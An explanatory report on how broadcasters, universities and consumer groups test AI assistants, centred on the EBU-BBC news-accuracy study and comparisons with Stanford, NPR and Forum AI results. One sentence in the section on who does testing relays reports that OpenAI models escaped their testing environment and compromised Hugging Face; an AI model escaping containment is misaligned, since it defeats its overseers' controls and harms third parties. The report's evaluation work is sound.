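# Broadcasters, Libraries, Universities and Consumer Groups as Independent Testers of AI

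## What is an AI evaluation, and who carries them out?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI system that produces a judgement other people can check. The system may be a model (the trained program that turns a question into an answer) or a finished product that contains one. Developers (companies that build models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic), the firms they hire and government institutes do most of this testing. Public broadcasters, libraries, universities and consumer groups also test AI, usually by using it as a customer would. Consumer groups have tested ordinary goods for almost a century, but AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are a newer subject for testing. These products answer questions in ordinary language and often search the web first.

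Someone who posts a screenshot of a nonsensical ChatGPT answer has found an error but has not evaluated the chatbot. One screenshot cannot show how often the error occurs, whether a rival product makes it too, or whether the question was fair.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A tester might want to know, for example, whether AI assistants give renters correct answers about getting a deposit back. NAAIMES, a network of state institutes from nine countries and the European Union, sets out a procedure for outside testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The procedure covers tests that a machine marks, but most of the steps apply just as well when people do the marking.

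The tester starts by deciding what to measure. "How often does the free app correctly answer a question that a renter in England might ask about a deposit?" is a better question than "Are assistants good at housing law?", which is too loose to score. It specifies the product, the user, the country and the subject, and so limits what anyone can claim from the result. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a round-up from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a recommendation from France's national institute that testers short of time or money think first about who will use the result and which findings would change their next step.

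The tester then chooses the questions and might take 200 from the records of a housing advice line, some easy and some hard. If every assistant gets every question right, the tester cannot tell them apart. A ready-made benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, would save work and allow comparison with earlier results. But developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which may include a published benchmark, and a model can then score better on it than it would on new questions. NAAIMES suggests keeping the questions or the answers private.

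The number of questions also affects how precise a score is. An assistant that gets 150 out of 200 right scores 75 per cent, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. With 50 questions the margin is about 12 points, and most differences between assistants would be smaller than that.

An assistant can answer the same question differently on a second try, with web search switched off, or late in a long conversation. The tester therefore writes a protocol that specifies the exact wording of the questions, the app and type of account, the dates, the number of repeats, and a fresh conversation for each question. The tester follows the same protocol for every assistant and saves every answer.

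Markers need a standard, so a housing lawyer could write a model answer for each question and a rule for what counts as correct, partly correct or wrong. Two people then mark the answers separately, and the tester works out how often they give the same mark, a figure known as rater agreement. Some of that agreement can be due to chance. Two raters who each marked three-quarters of the answers correct and the rest wrong, at random, would still agree on five answers in eight on average. A second language model can do the marking far more cheaply. NAAIMES says testers who use one should compare its marks with human ones on a representative sample, and warns that automation can bias a test towards things that are easy to score automatically.

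The assistant scores 75 per cent, which can only be judged against a baseline, the result of some alternative. If renters with a search engine get 60 per cent of the questions right, the assistant helps them, but if they get 90 per cent, it leaves them worse informed.

Finally, the tester reports the score together with the questions, the protocol, the marking rule, the margin of error and the limitations. In the same AISI round-up, Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency but would withhold sensitive material, such as data on biological hazards or working methods for getting past a model's safeguards. A test about rental deposits contains little that needs to be withheld, apart from some questions that the tester wants to keep out of training data.

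The whole sequence fits the three stages in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency: define the objective and select the benchmark, run the test, then analyse and report. NIST concedes that benchmark tests of this kind "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

### Capability, safety and service quality

The renters' test measures service quality, meaning whether a product serves the person who uses it. With a different aim, nearly every step changes.

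A capability test is meant to measure what a model can do at its best. Testers rewrite the prompts, try again and adjust the settings, a process called elicitation, because a model may have abilities that it does not display under default settings. A tester might give the model the full text of the housing statutes and see whether it can work through a difficult dispute. Elicitation would inflate the score in the renters' test, since most renters type their question once and read the answer.

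Safety tests check whether a system does things it should not, such as helping a landlord forge an inspection report. In red-team testing, testers deliberately attack the safeguards to find a way past them. Propensity tests measure how likely the model is to behave in a certain way. Human uplift studies test whether the model makes people better at a task, which may be a harmful one, by comparing people who have the model with people who have only, say, an internet search.

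Attendees at a meeting that AISI wrote up pointed out that evaluations, such as scores on public benchmarks, do not always measure risk. For example, a model may score highly on a chemistry benchmark and still refuse to help someone poison another person.

Service quality depends on the app as well as the model. The app adds web search, instructions the user never sees, and often content filters, which are separate programs that block questions or answers on sensitive topics. Singapore's institute distinguishes testing a model from testing a whole system, and wants tests that resemble the way people use the system. The categories overlap, so an assistant that gives the wrong dose of a medicine has failed on both safety and service.

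### Why everyday answers need testing

Much outside testing concerns extreme dangers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* how outside tests for dangerous capabilities have become part of developers' pre-release risk assessments. A single wrong answer about a deposit or a news story does far less damage, but such errors matter because so many people now ask AI these questions.

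The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) is the usual source for figures on how many people use AI for news. The institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed 97,520 people in 48 markets and found that 10 per cent use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Among people under 35, the figure was 16 per cent.

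News is only a small part of what people ask AI about. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports on a separate survey of nine countries, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). In the six countries with earlier data, 51 per cent of respondents now use standalone AI assistants every week. Some 38 per cent had used AI to get information in the previous week, up from 11 per cent in 2024. About 20 per cent had used it for advice, 18 per cent for answers to factual questions and 9 per cent for news. Many people also come across AI answers without looking for them, and 57 per cent had seen or used one in a search engine that week.

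Simon found that 75 per cent of people who had asked AI factual questions trusted the answers. The Reuters Institute found that, by their own account, only 42 per cent of people who use chatbots for news always or often click through to the original source. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that a third of these users have asked a chatbot to judge whether a news source is reliable.

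There is some reason to worry less about AI errors in news than in other subjects. Only 1 per cent of respondents call AI their main source of news, and people who use chatbots for news tend to be heavy news consumers who are likely to see the same story elsewhere. A renter who asks a chatbot about a deposit has less protection, because the evening news won't correct a wrong answer.

Usage figures need as much care as test scores. The Reuters Institute put weekly use of chatbots for news in the UK at 4 per cent, the lowest of its 48 markets. Three months later, *News Report 2026* (2026), from the UK media regulator Ofcom, put the share of adults using AI tools for news at 21 per cent. Both figures can be right, because the Reuters Institute counted use of standalone chatbots in a single week, while Ofcom asked about a whole month and encouraged people to include news they had merely come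 across. Ofcom interviewed 5,397 adults, and the share reached 37 per cent among those aged 25 to 34, as Ponsford (2026) noted in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*.

### Who does the testing

Developer evaluators work inside the company that makes the model, so they can test it during development and have faults fixed before customers see them. Their testing also carries risks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, a trade press article, refers to reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

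A contracted evaluator is an outside body that tests a model by agreement with the model's developer, with or without payment. For example, Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and according to Charnock and colleagues it had less than a week.

State evaluators are government bodies such as the UK's AISI, the other members of NAAIMES, and NIST. NIST's new testing programme uses data that models have not seen. PYMNTS reported that the programme will begin with models that handle images as well as text.

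Public interest evaluators are broadcasters, libraries, universities and consumer groups that test AI for the public and belong to neither a developer nor a government department. In the best-known example, a 2025 study, 22 public broadcasters tested AI assistants on the news. More recently, researchers at Princeton University have been measuring the reliability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They sent their findings to NIST in March 2026 in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

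The boundaries between types of evaluator depend on the work an institution does rather than its name. A university laboratory that tests an unreleased model by agreement with its developer is, for that project, a contracted evaluator. A public broadcaster may be publicly funded without being part of a government department.

### Three levels of access

What a tester can find out depends partly on what the developer lets it touch.

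| Level | What the tester can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Product-level access | Use the same app or website as any customer | Slow, and safeguards may hide what the model could do without them |
| API access | Send questions to a model by program, thousands at a time | Answers can differ from those in the consumer product |
| Deep access | Examine what customers never get: unreleased models, models with safeguards switched off, internal records or staff | The developer has to agree |

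Specialists often classify tests differently, by how far into the model the tester can look. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the tester can see all of the internals and even retrain the model. These categories do not show whether an ordinary customer could use the same model, since a black-box test may involve one that nobody outside the developer has used.

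Charnock and colleagues consider the commercial product poorly suited to testing for dangerous capabilities. Its safeguards can hide the upper limit of what the model can do, and caps on the number of questions may leave the tester with too few answers for a statistically sound result. The caps also affect the renters' test, but the safeguards are mostly not a problem there, because the test is meant to measure the answers renters get, and renters use the product with its safeguards on.

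### Four questions about any tester

Access is one of four criteria for comparing testers. Each comes down to a question that evidence can answer.

- Access: which version of the system did the tester use, for how long, and what could it see that a customer could not? A good test report gives the product or model, the dates and the settings.
- Funding: who paid for the test, and how much of the tester's income comes from developers or from a government? Annual accounts, grant records and contracts can settle this.
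- Expertise: can the tester show that its method works? Its staff's qualifications count for something, but published questions, rater agreement, margins of error and successful repetition by others count for more.
- Independence: could the developer or the funder choose the questions, see the results early, or delay or block publication? The terms of the agreement are the best evidence, followed by a record of publishing results that the funder disliked.

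A tester can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a developer may give a tester deeper access to a model on condition that the tester limits what it tells the public. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the ways developers can protect themselves when they give outsiders such access.

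## What did the public broadcasters' joint study of AI assistants find?

In the summer of 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed thousands of answers that AI assistants had given to questions about the news, and found a significant problem in 45 per cent of them. The BBC led the study, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated it. The results appear in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The 45 per cent figure means little without a breakdown, because it covers faults as different as a wrong death toll and a missing link.

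### The BBC's first test

The joint study grew out of a smaller one. In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. BBC journalists who knew the subjects marked the answers. They found significant issues in 51 per cent of the answers and at least some issues in about nine out of ten, according to Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*. Gemini, for instance, said that Britain's National Health Service recommends methods other than vaping to smokers who want to quit, but the NHS does recommend vaping. Of 62 answers that quoted BBC articles, eight altered the quote or used one that was not in the article. Owen (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT included Ismail Haniyeh in the leadership of Hamas five months after his assassination.

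The BBC published these results in February 2025. They came from one broadcaster working in one language, and Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, wanted to repeat the test with other newsrooms. He told Borchardt (2025) in *Q&A with Peter Archer* that he wanted to find out whether the assistants change over time and whether newsrooms in smaller languages see the same problems or more of them.

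### How the broadcasters ran the joint study

The 22 broadcasters came from 18 countries and worked in 14 languages. They included Germany's ZDF, NPR in the United States, Georgia's GPB and Ukraine's Suspilne. Finland's Yle took part in both Finnish and Swedish, so the study had 23 sets of answers.

All the broadcasters used the same 30 core questions. The BBC and EBU took them from searches their audiences had typed, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". From a longer list, they kept the questions on which the most broadcasters had published something, so that the assistants would have material to draw on. They ignored difficulty and did not try to trick the assistants. They also did not use clever prompts to get better answers, because they had little evidence that ordinary users do. Some broadcasters added questions about local news, but the main statistics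 exclude those.

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of the four assistants, using the default settings and a new chat for each question. The researchers chose these versions because most people probably use them, and because they think accurate news should not depend on paying. They considered including AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results, but Google often showed none for questions about current news.

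Every question began with a short instruction to use the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their websites but lifted those blocks while collecting the answers.

Thirty questions, four assistants and 23 sets make 2,760 possible answers. The final count was 2,709 because some assistants refused a question, some attempts failed and some markers fell ill. Including another 353 answers to the local questions, 271 journalists marked about eleven answers each. Some reported that a single answer could take several hours to check.

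The journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer. They marked it on five criteria:

- Accuracy: are the facts right? A separate question covered direct quotes.
- Sourcing: do the sources that the assistant gives support its claims?
- Opinion and fact: can the reader tell which is which, and whose opinion it is?
- Editorialising: has the assistant added a slant of its own to material that it credits to the broadcaster?
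- Context: does a reader who is not an expert get enough information to understand the answer?

Journalists rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, or chose "don't know". An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so later developments did not count against it. Each broadcaster's project team then checked whether the evidence supported every significant issue, and the central team made a further check.

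### One answer in detail

On 4 June 2025, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini answered that, according to Radio France, Musk allegedly had. It based this on a satirical segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts" and repeated a lewd joke from it as though the joke were news.

The link beside this claim led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph*, which contained none of the information in the answer. Gemini also described the gesture as part of Musk's appeal to white supremacists, antisemites and conspiracy theorists, and credited this to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The Wikipedia page attributes the claim to "some media outlets" and cites a subscriber-only article in *Le Monde*. A reader would have had to find the page, follow the reference and pay for the article to learn who had made the accusation.

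Gemini also altered a quote, changing the tense and adding "no, no" at the end. It presented the claim about Musk's appeal as fact rather than opinion. The Radio France journalist wrote that Gemini gave "zero context, nothing". The journalist also worried about the broadcaster's reputation, because a reader would take the joke for Radio France's own news.

The answer had faults in sourcing, quotation, opinion and context, but the EBU lists no false statement about the gesture itself. An answer can be very poor journalism without containing a plain factual error, and this matters a good deal for Gemini's results.

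### The ranking depends on what one counts

Across all four assistants, 31 per cent of answers had a significant problem with sourcing, 20 per cent with accuracy (including quotes) and 14 per cent with context. Eighty-one per cent of answers had at least one problem, significant or minor.

Gemini did worst by far, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 37 per cent for Copilot, 36 per cent for ChatGPT and 30 per cent for Perplexity. The counts in the appendix look rather different.

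| Answers with a significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General accuracy | 135 of 678 (20%) | 124 of 675 (18%) | 94 of 675 (14%) | 111 of 681 (16%) |
| Direct quotes, where the answer had any | 28 of 262 (11%) | 8 of 190 (4%) | 59 of 290 (20%) | 33 of 311 (11%) |
| Sourcing | 160 of 678 (24%) | 104 of 675 (15%) | 483 of 675 (72%) | 101 of 681 (15%) |
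| Opinion presented as fact | 51 of 678 (8%) | 40 of 675 (6%) | 41 of 675 (6%) | 44 of 681 (6%) |
| Editorialising, where the answer used the broadcaster's content | 17 of 469 (4%) | 19 of 564 (3%) | 64 of 568 (11%) | 41 of 620 (7%) |
| Context | 68 of 678 (10%) | 157 of 675 (23%) | 85 of 675 (13%) | 66 of 681 (10%) |

Gemini did best on general accuracy and ChatGPT did worst, although Gemini's lead over Perplexity was small enough to be due to chance. Gemini's advantage disappears when misquotations count as inaccuracies, and all four assistants then have inaccuracy rates between 18 and 22 per cent. Copilot rarely misquoted anyone but often left out context, probably because, as Sweden's SVT suggested, it wrote the shortest answers.

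Gemini came last because of its sourcing. An answer failed on sourcing if it had no link to a specific page, even if everything in it was true, and 42 per cent of Gemini's answers had no such link. In 54 per cent, Gemini used phrases such as "according to Radio France" but linked to another organisation or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4 per cent of its answers. Overall, 76 per cent of Gemini's answers had a significant problem and 72 per cent had one with sourcing, so only about 4 per cent failed purely on other grounds, compared with 22 per cent of Copilot's.

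Without the sourcing criterion, the overall figure of 45 per cent would also fall, to somewhere between 20 per cent, the share of answers with accuracy problems, and 45. In the press release announcing the study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said that assistants "misrepresent" the news 45 per cent of the time. That is too strong, because a correct answer without a link does not misrepresent anything. A narrower figure in the full report is closer to a measure of misrepresentation. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15 per cent got that content significantly wrong.

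Missing links are still a fault, because a reader who cannot see where a claim comes from has to trust it or start again with a search engine. But people would draw opposite conclusions about Gemini from this study depending on whether they were choosing an assistant for its facts or its references.

### Where the assistants went wrong

Results varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 per cent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, as did 47 per cent of answers about how many people the Myanmar earthquake killed, but only 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants had the most trouble with stories involving changing numbers or many actors, and with questions that require separating facts from opinions, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator.

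Many errors came from old information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the current Pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. It also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including the local ones. A refusal would have been better than Gemini's answer when Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days, but Gemini denied that any had been stuck and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

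The share of answers with a significant problem also varied between broadcasters, from 26 per cent at one to 67 per cent at another. The EBU warns against using these figures to rank languages, since each broadcaster marked only about 120 core answers and the study was not designed for such comparisons. Answers in English were much less likely to have no links, a difference that did not depend on anyone's judgement because measuring it only involved looking for web addresses.

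### Did the assistants improve?

Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so only its results allow a comparison over time. In its first round, 51 per cent of 362 answers had a significant problem. In the second, 37 per cent of 237 answers did. The second sample included answers to some local questions that the BBC added to enlarge it.

The fall is too large to be due to chance alone. Most of it came from improvements in areas other than accuracy. Problems with context fell from 22 to 13 per cent, and problems with separating opinion from fact fell from 12 to 3 per cent. Copilot's sourcing problems fell from 27 to 10 per cent, while Gemini's stayed at about 47 per cent. Accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent, a change that could be due to chance in samples of this size. Gemini and Copilot accounted for that improvement, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

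It is hard to say how much of this was real progress, because the test changed between rounds. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones. If the paid versions were better, the switch would have hidden some improvement. The questions also probably became easier. Coordinating 22 broadcasters meant settling the questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which assistants handle badly.

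### How the design affected the results

The instruction to use a broadcaster's own sources is the oddest part of the design. The researchers wanted to reproduce normal use of an assistant, but few people begin a question with "Use NPR sources where possible". They added the instruction because they also wanted to see what assistants do with the broadcasters' journalism, which required the assistants to use it. They point out that the assistants could still cite other publishers and that markers did not penalise them for doing so.

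Even so, the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources may have caused some of the faults. The EBU suspects that it led Gemini to write "according to" a broadcaster without giving a proper link. Gemini also might not have used a comedy segment if Radio France had not asked for Radio France sources. But the other three assistants received the same instruction and rarely responded this way, and a user who asks for BBC sources should get real ones. The fault is therefore Gemini's, though the study cannot establish how often it would occur in ordinary use. Repeating the questions without the instruction would have helped to settle this, but the broadcasters published no such comparison.

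Lifting the access blocks had the same purpose. The BBC told Owen that for its first test it had changed its robots.txt file, which contains a website's instructions to automated visitors. The blocks went back up after both tests. The results therefore describe assistants that were allowed to read the broadcasters' sites, while the assistants ordinary users rely on are often blocked. Blocking could make answers better or worse. An assistant that cannot read the BBC cannot garble a BBC article, but it may use a less reliable source instead.

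Access to the broadcasters' content may not have been equal during the test either. Norway's NRK found that Perplexity and ChatGPT said they could not reach its content while listing links to it. Of the 108 sources ChatGPT gave Radio-Canada, 58 per cent came from Wikipedia. The EBU thinks this may be because Radio-Canada's parent company is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright.

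The study also has no baseline, such as how a search engine would have done on the same 30 questions, or how often journalists would find significant problems in one another's articles if they marked them blind. The researchers set out to measure how common the problems were. They acknowledge that all news organisations make mistakes of this kind, while arguing that newsrooms have procedures for correcting them. That is a fair point about accountability, but it does not help a reader decide whether to ask ChatGPT or search Google. NPR, one of the 22, later took part in a separate test of foreign propaganda that did include search engines. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly did better.

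The broadcasters gave their markers written and video briefings, definitions, and examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. But they published no measure of agreement between markers, and there is some reason to think that standards differed between newsrooms. Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster, tested the assistants in English, as the BBC did. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports significant issues in 53 per cent of DW's answers, against 37 per cent of the BBC's. Language cannot explain that gap, but differences between the two websites or in the local questions might, as might stricter marking at DW. The EBU accepts that differences in marking probably account for some of the variation between broadcasters.

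After journalists marked the answers, the project teams reviewed every significant issue, which would have caught some verdicts that were too harsh. The EBU describes no similar review of the answers that journalists passed, so the checks probably lowered the total number of significant issues, if anything.

A more awkward problem is that the journalists were judging what assistants had done with their own organisations' work. This made them well placed to recognise a misquotation or an outdated article, but they also applied their newsroom's standards. One BBC question concerned Peter Sullivan, whose murder conviction a British court had quashed after 38 years. ChatGPT answered that the police had reopened their investigation after the exoneration, but the BBC article made clear that the new inquiry had begun while the appeal was under way. The BBC journalist called this "materially unfair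 to Merseyside Police". That is a serious error at a broadcaster that has to answer formal complaints, though many readers would regard it as a slip.

Hiding the assistants' names helped prevent bias for or against particular companies, although Copilot's short answers and Perplexity's long lists of links may have given some of the names away. It could not prevent bias from journalists who dislike AI assistants in general, and broadcasters have commercial reasons to care how AI companies use their work. Having people from outside the news industry mark a sample of the same answers could have tested for this bias.

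The instruction and the broad definition of a sourcing failure probably raised the 45 per cent figure, while the mostly settled news stories and the absence of trick questions probably lowered it. Basic factual errors, such as naming the wrong Pope, are the hardest to dismiss because they don't depend on who marks the answer. About one in five answers from each assistant had accuracy problems.

### The companies' replies and what followed

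In the initial coverage, the companies said little about the study and nothing about its method or numbers. Reuters' *AI assistants make widespread errors about the news, new research shows* includes only positions they had taken earlier. Google had written that it welcomes feedback on Gemini. OpenAI and Microsoft had described hallucinations, meaning false or misleading answers that a model makes up, as a problem they were trying to solve. Perplexity advertised 93.9 per cent factual accuracy for one of its "Deep Research" modes, but the broadcasters tested the free default. DW reprinted a statement OpenAI had given the BBC in February, which said that ChatGPT helps 300 million weekly users find good content through summaries, quotes and clear links.

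The broadcasters also published the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to the errors they had found. It begins with four things a good answer needs: accuracy, context, a clear line between opinion and fact, and sources readers can check. It then defines 38 types of error, most with examples from the study, and sorts them into seven groups. The largest group, sourcing, has 14 types.

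The definitions are finer than the study's five criteria. "Inaccurate" covers many kinds of error, and a developer trying to fix an assistant needs to know which kind it is making. One type is a claim with the wrong scope, as when ChatGPT gave the number of bird flu cases in the UK as the total for the UK and Europe. Another is faulty logic, as when Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's GPB about Musk making a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not made one. A third is the omission of an important detail. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, but the researchers it cited had only had enough data to examine 29 of them, so the 25 were most of the events they examined.

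The EBU offers the Toolkit to developers, newsrooms, researchers and teachers of media literacy, and does not claim that the list is complete. Other testers can use the definitions in their own marking guides. Two people may still disagree about whether an omission matters, but they will be working from the same definition.

The study's percentages are more out of date than its definitions. The broadcasters tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash. OpenAI had already moved free users to a version of GPT-5 by the time the study came out, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced the tested models. The results therefore describe the assistants of mid-2025 and don't measure how today's perform.

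In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round appears to have come out. At a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, the EBU called for AI companies to be held accountable. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered the call, still gave the October 2025 figures.

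## Why do tests of AI assistants on the news give such different results?

In May 2026 a team based mainly at Stanford University reported that the best AI models correctly answered more than nine in ten questions about the day's news. The same month Forum AI, an American start-up, reported that nine in ten chatbot answers about elections had something materially wrong with them. The public broadcasters' figure of 45 per cent, from a year earlier, falls in between. Some of the difference comes from the models, but most comes from what the testers asked and what they counted as a failure.

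### Questions with one right answer

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, ran the Stanford test on 14 consecutive days in February 2026. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day from each service's articles, 2,100 in all. Each question was about one detail, such as what had cut short NASA's first rehearsal for the Artemis II launch (a hydrogen leak), and had five answer options. Six models from four developers, all with web search on, answered the same questions at the same time.

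Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 per cent right, xAI's Grok 4 95.0, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4 and GPT-5 85.0. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0 per cent. The average was 88 per cent. In a roughly similar test of English news questions, the best systems scored about 60 per cent in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024.

The multiple-choice options helped the models a great deal. Guessing alone gets one question in five right, and a model whose training data covers the background to a story can rule out some options without reading the news. When the researchers switched off web search for the US and Canada questions, the models still got 51 to 61 per cent right. In April the researchers put one day's questions to the models with and without the options. Average accuracy was 87 per cent with the options and 70 or 71 per cent without them, depending on which of three language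 models marked the free answers. The ranking of the models stayed the same.

Multiple-choice tests also reward guessing, according to OpenAI research cited in CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025). A model can score a point by guessing but never by admitting it does not know, so developers who train for high scores on such tests also train their models to guess.

Most of the errors began with the search. In 39 per cent of the 1,497 errors, the model found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33 per cent it found an article on the right subject that gave different details. Models that found a suitable source almost always read it correctly. These shares are approximate because three language models sorted the errors, and all three agreed on only about half of them.

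Search also explains much of the poor result in Hindi, the language in which all six models did worst. Average accuracy was 79 per cent, compared with 89 to 91 per cent for the other five services. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but models found English pages that gave 10 to 12 per cent and answered from those. They cited English Wikipedia for Hindi questions more often than any Hindi news outlet. The study's design may account for part of the gap, because the researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, and BBC Hindi carries more of the local news that models handle badly in any language.

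### Questions with a falsehood in them

People often misremember the news, so Suzgun and colleagues also changed one detail in some of the English questions. One article credited the Center for Progressive Reform with an estimate that the White House had begun or completed 53 per cent of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question credited the Heritage Foundation instead. A sixth option let the model answer that it had too little information.

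The four models in this part of the test scored 88 to 96 per cent on ordinary questions. On questions altered to include a false detail, Grok 4 scored 70 per cent, Claude scored 46, and GPT-5 scored 19, which is about the same as random guessing. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. Claude noticed 78 per cent of the false details but often chose a wrong option anyway. In those cases, a person reading its full answer would still have seen a warning.

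Chatbots did much better in July 2026, when NPR, one of the 22 broadcasters, tested them with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and the testers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

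NPR's reviewers checked whether an answer challenged the false story at the start, analysed it accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a "debunk", one that did one or two was "muddled", and one that did none was a complete failure. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

Much of the gap between the two results probably comes from the testers' choice of falsehoods. When state propaganda has spread widely enough for NewsGuard to track it, journalists have often published reports contradicting it, which a chatbot can find. But nobody had rebutted the small errors that the Stanford team had just invented. Also, half of NPR's questions were neutral, and some of the chatbots were probably running newer models by July.

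Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Rarity is a good reason not to treat NPR's result as a general error rate, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what happens when a user does ask about propaganda.

### Marking the whole answer

Campbell Brown, a former television anchor who later ran news at Meta, founded Forum AI with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on trust and safety there. The company evaluates AI systems for a monthly fee and offers developers training data, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025). Its early investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, which competes with the chatbots Forum AI tested. Forum AI therefore has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need its help, which is a reason to look closely at how it counts failures.

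For its benchmark, NewsBench, Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 answers. Language models marked the answers for factual accuracy, neutrality and the quality of sources, although *Introducing NewsBench* calls the answers "expert-judged". Former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other experts had defined a good answer, and the company adjusted its AI judges to match their views.

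The judges failed an election answer if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. They failed 90 per cent of the answers. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error. So more than half of the answers failed only because of partisan leaning or sourcing.

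Across all subjects, about 30 per cent of answers contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT did best, with errors in 9 per cent of its answers, followed by Gemini with 25, Claude with 41 and Grok with 43. That nearly reverses the Stanford ranking, in which Grok came second and GPT-5 second to last. The versions differed, since Suzgun and colleagues tested a GPT-5 model from August 2025 and Forum AI's examples include GPT-5.5. Results also depend on whether a test marks single facts or whole answers. Suppose an answer contains ten factual claims and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, about 60 per cent. A chatbot that scores 95 per cent on single facts could therefore have an error in about 40 per cent of its answers, and chatbots that write longer answers have more chances to make one.

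| | EBU | Suzgun and colleagues | NPR | Forum AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit marked | Whole answer | One detail | Handling of one false story | Whole answer |
| Reason to fail an answer | A significant problem on any criterion | Wrong option | Anything short of a full debunk | Factual error, partisan lean or poor source |
| Source of questions | Audience searches | BBC articles, by way of a language model | State propaganda | Prompts on politics, health, the economy and other subjects |
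| Access | Product | API | Product | Unspecified |
| Marker | Journalists | Software; language models for free answers | Journalists, using NewsGuard's fact checks | Language models adjusted to match experts |
| Date | May–June 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 | Published May 2026 |
| Failure rate | 45% | 12% with options, 29–30% without | About 25% | 90% on elections |

Every extra criterion raises the failure rate. An answer with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of three unrelated criteria has only a 73 per cent chance of passing all three.

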